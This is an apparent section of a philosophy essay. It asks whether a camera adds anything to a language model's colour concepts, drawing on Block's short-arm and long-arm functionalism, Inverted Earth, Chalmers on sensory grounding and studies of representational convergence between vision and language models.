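Block also warns against matching states after the fact. Someone could shout "one" at a bucket of water twice, pair the water's condition at the first shout with S1 and its condition at the second with S2, and let the heat it gave off stand for "Odd" and "Even". The bucket still isn't counting, because being in S1 also requires that a different input would have had a different result.

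Alignment studies do better than the bucket because they give a language model many different captions and get different vectors, which shows that the vectors depend on the captions. The scores don't measure whether the vectors also depend on what is in front of the computer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most successful functionalist accounts of colour define a colour experience partly by its place among similar experiences and partly by its causes and effects. An experience of reddish orange, for example, is produced by looking at certain colour samples and leads to judgements about which other colours it resembles. Those judgements then affect how the person sorts things. In an alignment study, by contrast, the researchers calculate the similarities, and the model may never use them.

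### Short-arm and long-arm roles

A theory of mind can't count every cause and effect of a mental state as part of its role. Block (1986) illustrates this with herring, which affect what they eat and what eats them, and may occasionally amuse penguins. Their culinary role includes only the causes and effects connected with human dining. Functionalists must similarly choose whether the role of a colour state includes the tomato being seen.

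Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, includes perception in a concept's functional role. In a 1987 paper quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he argues that this role involves relations to things in the world, past and future as well as present. Colour concepts have a special role in perception, but they also support inferences. For example, green is a sign that some fruits are unripe, and an object that is red in one place isn't also green there. A text-only model could learn these inferences, but it would lack the role in perception.

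In Block's own version, functional roles stop roughly at the skin. They begin with stimulation of the body's surface or signals from the sense organs, and end with movements or the brain's commands to the muscles. Block calls these roles "short-armed" and Harman's "long-armed". The short-arm role of a colour state begins at the image sensor in a model with a camera, and with the characters received in a text-only model.

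On the short-arm view, the importance of sensing depends on how the theory describes inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if the theory defines them as activity in specific receptors, creatures with different nervous systems can't share beliefs even if they reason and behave alike. A model that takes in pixels and one that takes in characters would also have different states by definition. This would be weak support for the importance of sensing, since two models whose cameras have different sensors might also fail to share states. If the theory describes inputs more abstractly, the difference between pixels and characters may disappear, but the theory may then attribute minds to things like the economy of Bolivia. Anyone who argues that sensing has no role of its own therefore has to explain how abstract the description should be.

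The long-arm view doesn't automatically favour models with sensors either. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech but still use "elm" to refer to elms. Harman explains this by counting the experts who can tell them apart as part of the word's role. If the role of "elm" can extend to elms through experts, the role of "red" in a text-only model can extend to tomatoes through the people who wrote its training text.

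Block suspects that his disagreement with Harman may be only verbal. He imagines a traveller who lands on Twin Earth, a planet invented by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, where a different substance looks and tastes like water. The traveller radios home, "Surrounded by water." Harman's view might seem to make this message true, because the traveller is in contact with the other substance. Harman agrees that it is false, and explains this by taking into account the substance the traveller normally calls "water". Block replies that such additions look like an ordinary theory of reference. Removing the part of a long-arm role that lies outside the body leaves a short-arm role.

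If Block is right, both sides can agree that a camera adds a causal path from the tomato to the model. They disagree about whether the part of that path outside the machine belongs to the state's functional role or to a separate account of what the state is about.

### Inverted Earth

Two systems can have exactly the same internal relations but different long-arm roles. The best-known example is from Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, Block credits the example to Harman, whose kind of functionalism it challenges.

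Block (1995), in *Qualia*, describes a planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants also swap their colour words, calling the yellow sky "blue". Suppose your identical twin has lived there since birth, wearing lenses that invert colours. When he looks at his yellow sky, his brain receives the same signals that yours receives from a blue one. Block stipulates that your brains are identical down to the molecule, and you both say that your sky is "blue".

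The difference lies outside your bodies, where blue things cause your state and yellow things cause his. If someone gave you both the same colour chips from Earth and asked each of you to match the sky, you would choose a blue chip and he would choose a yellow one. Any similarity score between the two brains would be perfect, even though the long-arm roles of their colour states were reversed.

Block concludes that the twins have the same experience, so experience can't be a long-arm role. One reason is his assumption that identical brains have identical experiences, which a long-arm functionalist can reject. His other reason, which doesn't need that assumption, is that you would notice no difference on waking if someone drugged you, gave you inverting lenses and put you in your twin's bed.

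A functionalist might reply that experience depends on short-arm roles, which the twins share. Block then asks what internal difference would distinguish an experience of red from one of green. He rejects beliefs such as "blood is red" as the answer by imagining someone raised in a room where a computer changes the colour of everything at least every ten seconds. That person would see colours without having any such beliefs.

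Text-only models are in nearly the opposite position. They have plenty of information connecting red with blood and green with grass, but no coloured object in view. If Block is right about the person in the room, such associations aren't necessary for colour experience. A short-arm functionalist could still appeal to the irregular spacing of the colours, which doesn't depend on beliefs about blood or grass.

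### A tomato in front of two models

Suppose a text-only model and a model with a camera represent colours with exactly the same pattern of distances, so that red is as close to orange in one as in the other. Someone puts a tomato in front of each computer and asks what colour it is. Sometimes the person also types "the tomato is red" to the text-only model. The camera model receives only the question and the picture.

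| Situation | Text-only model | Model with a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Red tomato, no report | The question arrives without any information about this tomato. The model's state reflects what tomatoes are usually like, and it can only guess "red". | Light from the tomato produces reddish pixels. The model enters its state for red and answers "red". |
| Red tomato, report says "red" | The words put the model in its state for red, and it answers "red". | The pixels have the same effect as before, and it answers "red". |
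| Green tomato, report says "red" | The same words have the same effect, and it answers "red". | Greenish pixels put the model in its state for green, and it answers "green". |

The models are in corresponding states and give the same answer when the tomato is red and the report is true. When the tomato is green and the report is false, their answers differ, although the arrangement of colours inside each model hasn't changed.

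The text-only model's state depends on what a person types, and that person might be colour-blind, dishonest or looking at the wrong tomato. Repainting the tomato would change the model's state only if the person noticed and changed the report. The camera model's state depends on the light that reaches the sensor, so repainting the tomato would normally change that state directly.

Cameras can also mislead a model. A white ball under a red lamp can produce reddish pixels, so a vision-trained model can get the colour wrong because of unusual lighting, while a text-only model can get it wrong because a reporter lied.

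### Dependence on the present scene

A camera gives a vision-trained model a causal path from a particular tomato to the model's internal state. A text-only model has no such path until a person starts typing reports about the tomato. After that, the two paths differ only in degree of speed, detail and reliability.

A text channel can also work without a person. A simple colour meter could measure the tomato every second and send the word "red" or "green" to the text-only model. The model would then depend on the present scene even though nobody had trained it on images.

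In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that a person who sees a tomato can think about it directly, simply as "that". A system with no senses beyond language can refer to the tomato only indirectly, by borrowing the reference from a speaker who says "that tomato" or by using a description such as "the thing causing this message". Chalmers thinks that descriptions can serve some of the purposes of direct reference, but arguably not all of them.

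The convergence studies offer almost no evidence about what functional role sensing adds. They give models stored photographs and captions, so neither kind of model is responding to its current surroundings.

### Detail that captions omit

The sentence "The tomato is red" leaves out the exact shade, the bruise near the stem and the reflection of the window. Even if two models had identical maps of colour, the sentence would pick out only a broad region of the map, whereas a camera image could pick out a particular shade within it.

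Text could provide the missing detail in principle. A 224-by-224-pixel picture with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers. Written as hex codes, they would take about 300,000 characters, roughly a hundred times the length of a 480-word description. Pictures and text therefore differ only in degree, at least in how much information they can carry.

Using that information is harder. Huh and colleagues emphasise that a model trained on one modality can't immediately process raw data from another, even if the two modalities lead to the same representation. A language model would probably need training on many such lists of pixels to recognise a bruise in one. After that training, it would no longer be text-only in the relevant sense, because the lists are sensor data written as characters.

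The alignment results bear more directly on detail than on anything else sensing might add. Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions didn't produce fine-grained agreement between vision and language models. They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as each species perceives it. A tick perceives heat and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds may overlap only slightly.

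Sensors also omit information. Huh and colleagues point out that touch could convey the shapes in a scene but not its colours. A camera doesn't record the tomato's weight or smell, which a sentence could mention.

### Checking a report

A model that receives both a picture and a false report about it has a reason to doubt one of them. A text-only model can also notice some errors, for example if one message calls a tomato red and another calls the same tomato green and unripe. Chalmers argues that a thinker with only linguistic input could go further and use patterns in the messages to form theories about the world that produces them.

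Independent evidence matters more here than the format of the evidence. Suppose half the tomatoes are red and half are green, a reporter is right 95% of the time, and a camera model's colour judgement is also right 95% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 9.5% of cases, and every disagreement reveals an error. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.95^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.0028$$

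or about 0.28%, compared with 5% for either source alone. A second reporter who was equally reliable and made independent errors would help just as much. But reporters who copy each other, or who all look at the tomato under the same red lamp, would help much less.

A camera can give a model information about the world without a person describing what is there. This causal path differs in kind from one that runs through a human reporter, but a colour meter that sends text also removes the reporter. How well the model can then correct errors is a matter of degree.

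Alignment studies come close to testing false reports when researchers shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a tomato might be paired with a caption about a bridge. The language model's vector follows the wrong caption because the model receives only the caption. The alignment scores for shuffled pairs don't measure whether a model could detect the wrong captions.

### Guiding action

Harman, quoted by Block, remarks that something is the concept of danger partly because of how it affects action. The same could apply to "ripe" if a robot's state for ripeness leads it to pick one tomato and leave another. Similarity scores are weak evidence of such effects, because two models could represent ripeness identically even if only one controlled a robot arm.

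A model without sensors can still influence action through text, though. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models trained only on text succeeded at robotics tasks. Such a model might receive a description of the scene and write instructions for other software to carry out.

Sensing makes more difference when the robot has to adjust its movements as it goes. Suppose the tomato rolls off the table onto a ramp at half a metre per second. If a person needs three seconds to type its position, the tomato will have moved 1.5 metres by the time the robot gets the report. If a camera takes 30 pictures per second instead, the tomato moves less than two centimetres between pictures. A fast automatic text feed could reduce this delay, so the difference is again one of degree.

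Some of the experiments that transferred directions between models measured effects, but only on words and category scores. These results are evidence about what a state does inside a model and to its answers. Whether a text-only model's representation of a tomato could guide a hand is a separate empirical question.

### The case that training on images adds little

Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of training on both images and text could be that the model needs fewer examples. If both kinds of data lead to the same representation, either can help to build it. They expect a ratio between the two, with each pixel helping to train a language model as much as a certain number of words.

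The evidence from GPT-4 is mixed. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's results as showing that training on images improved performance on language tasks. Chalmers calls the improvement surprisingly small, because the text-only and image-trained versions typically had equal or very similar scores on standardised tests such as law exams. He suggests the images may simply have contained relevant information that the training text lacked.

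These tests are poor evidence against a role for sensing, because a law exam supplies everything the model needs in words. The exchange rate also applies only to general knowledge. More text can teach a model that ripe tomatoes are usually red, but text about other tomatoes can't establish the colour of the one on the table. Huh and colleagues' claim is about what a model can learn in training, so it could be entirely correct even if a model still needs a camera to observe its surroundings.

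Huh and colleagues also discuss William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind could, on gaining sight, tell shapes apart by vision alone. They think the person couldn't do so immediately but, after some visual experience, could easily connect visual shapes with those known by touch. They cite a 2011 study by Held and colleagues, in which children born blind quickly learned to do this after gaining sight.

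That reading supports sample efficiency, since knowledge from touch appears to speed up visual learning. But the children still needed visual experience, which suggests that a map of shapes isn't enough. The child also has to learn which visual signals correspond to which places on the map. A text-only model with a newly attached camera would have the same problem. The comparison is limited because the children had touched the shapes, whereas the model would have had only text.

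### Thinking without senses

Chalmers argues more broadly that thinking doesn't require sensing at all. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental imagery. It might begin with arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that we should therefore consider it possible unless we find a specific reason not to.

One such reason would be that every concept has a sensory component. Chalmers accepts this for some concepts, such as red, but thinks the evidence from people counts against it for abstract ones, such as two. Even if all human concepts were partly sensory, other kinds of thinker might have concepts that aren't. He acknowledges that his brief arguments are far from conclusive, and he doesn't claim that language models actually think.

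He then adds language to create a "thinker/talker", which can understand and produce sentences but has no sight, hearing or touch. It could learn about Barack Obama from messages, much as people learn about him from newspapers. Two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different substances by "water" because different communities had taught them the word. As on Inverted Earth, identical internal states would have different long-arm roles, but here language would connect those states to the world.

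Whether text input is a sense depends on the definition. Chalmers says ordinary senses have three features: they take in information from outside, they involve rich experience, and they represent things in an analogue or picture-like way. To be fair to his opponents, he counts any system with at least one of these features as having a sense. Text input qualifies under this definition, but he notes that a stricter one could exclude it.

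Vision may still play a distinctive role. Chalmers thinks a thinker/talker could use the word "red" knowledgeably without fully possessing the concept. He compares it to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary grows up in a black-and-white environment and learns every physical and functional fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like.

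Functionalists can describe at least part of what Mary gains. The philosopher David Lewis held that she gains abilities to imagine and recognise red, not knowledge of a new fact. Block objects that she can also reason with what she has learned, for instance that if seeing red is like this, seeing orange must be similar. He proposes that she acquires a new concept, based on an ability to recognise the experience, and so has a new way of knowing a fact she already knew. Mary could have learned from a table that red and orange are similar, so the new element in her thought is the concept she expresses with "this".

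### Trained on images or connected to a camera

A model trained on millions of images may not have a working sensor. If someone unplugs its camera and asks about the tomato, it has no more access to the present scene than a text-only model. The colour meter, by contrast, gives a model with no image training some information about the present scene.

Chalmers similarly distinguishes between having once been able to sense and being able to sense now. A person who loses their sight can still think about red using what they learned from seeing it, but they need another source of information to find out whether the tomato on the table has ripened.

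The convergence studies compare models that were trained differently, but they test them on stored images and text. A vision model might process an old photograph of a tomato, for example, while a language model processes its caption. Even perfect agreement between them would be evidence only about what different kinds of training produce, and a live camera could still add something.

On Harman's long-arm version of functionalism, the objects in the training photographs can be part of a state's role, because roles include relations to past things. On a short-arm version, training matters only because it shapes how the model is disposed to respond. Two models with the same design and weights would therefore have the same short-arm roles, even if one had learned its weights from images and the other had received a copy of them.

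An alignment score can't determine which of these causes count. The table shows what each result would imply under each of the two views. The available evidence supports coarse convergence.

| Result | Short-arm view | Long-arm view |
|---|---|---|
| Full convergence | The models could share colour states if those states also had the same effects and the theory treated pixels and words as equivalent inputs. | Both models could represent the same colours, but a working camera would still connect one of them to the present scene without a reporter. |
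| Coarse convergence | The models might share roles for broad groups, such as reds and greens, but probably not for similar shades. | Both could represent the same broad kinds of thing. Image training and a camera could each add details that captions omit. |
| No convergence | Shared roles would be less likely but still possible, because differently arranged vectors can have the same causes and effects. | Both could still represent the same things if each had the right causal connections to them. |
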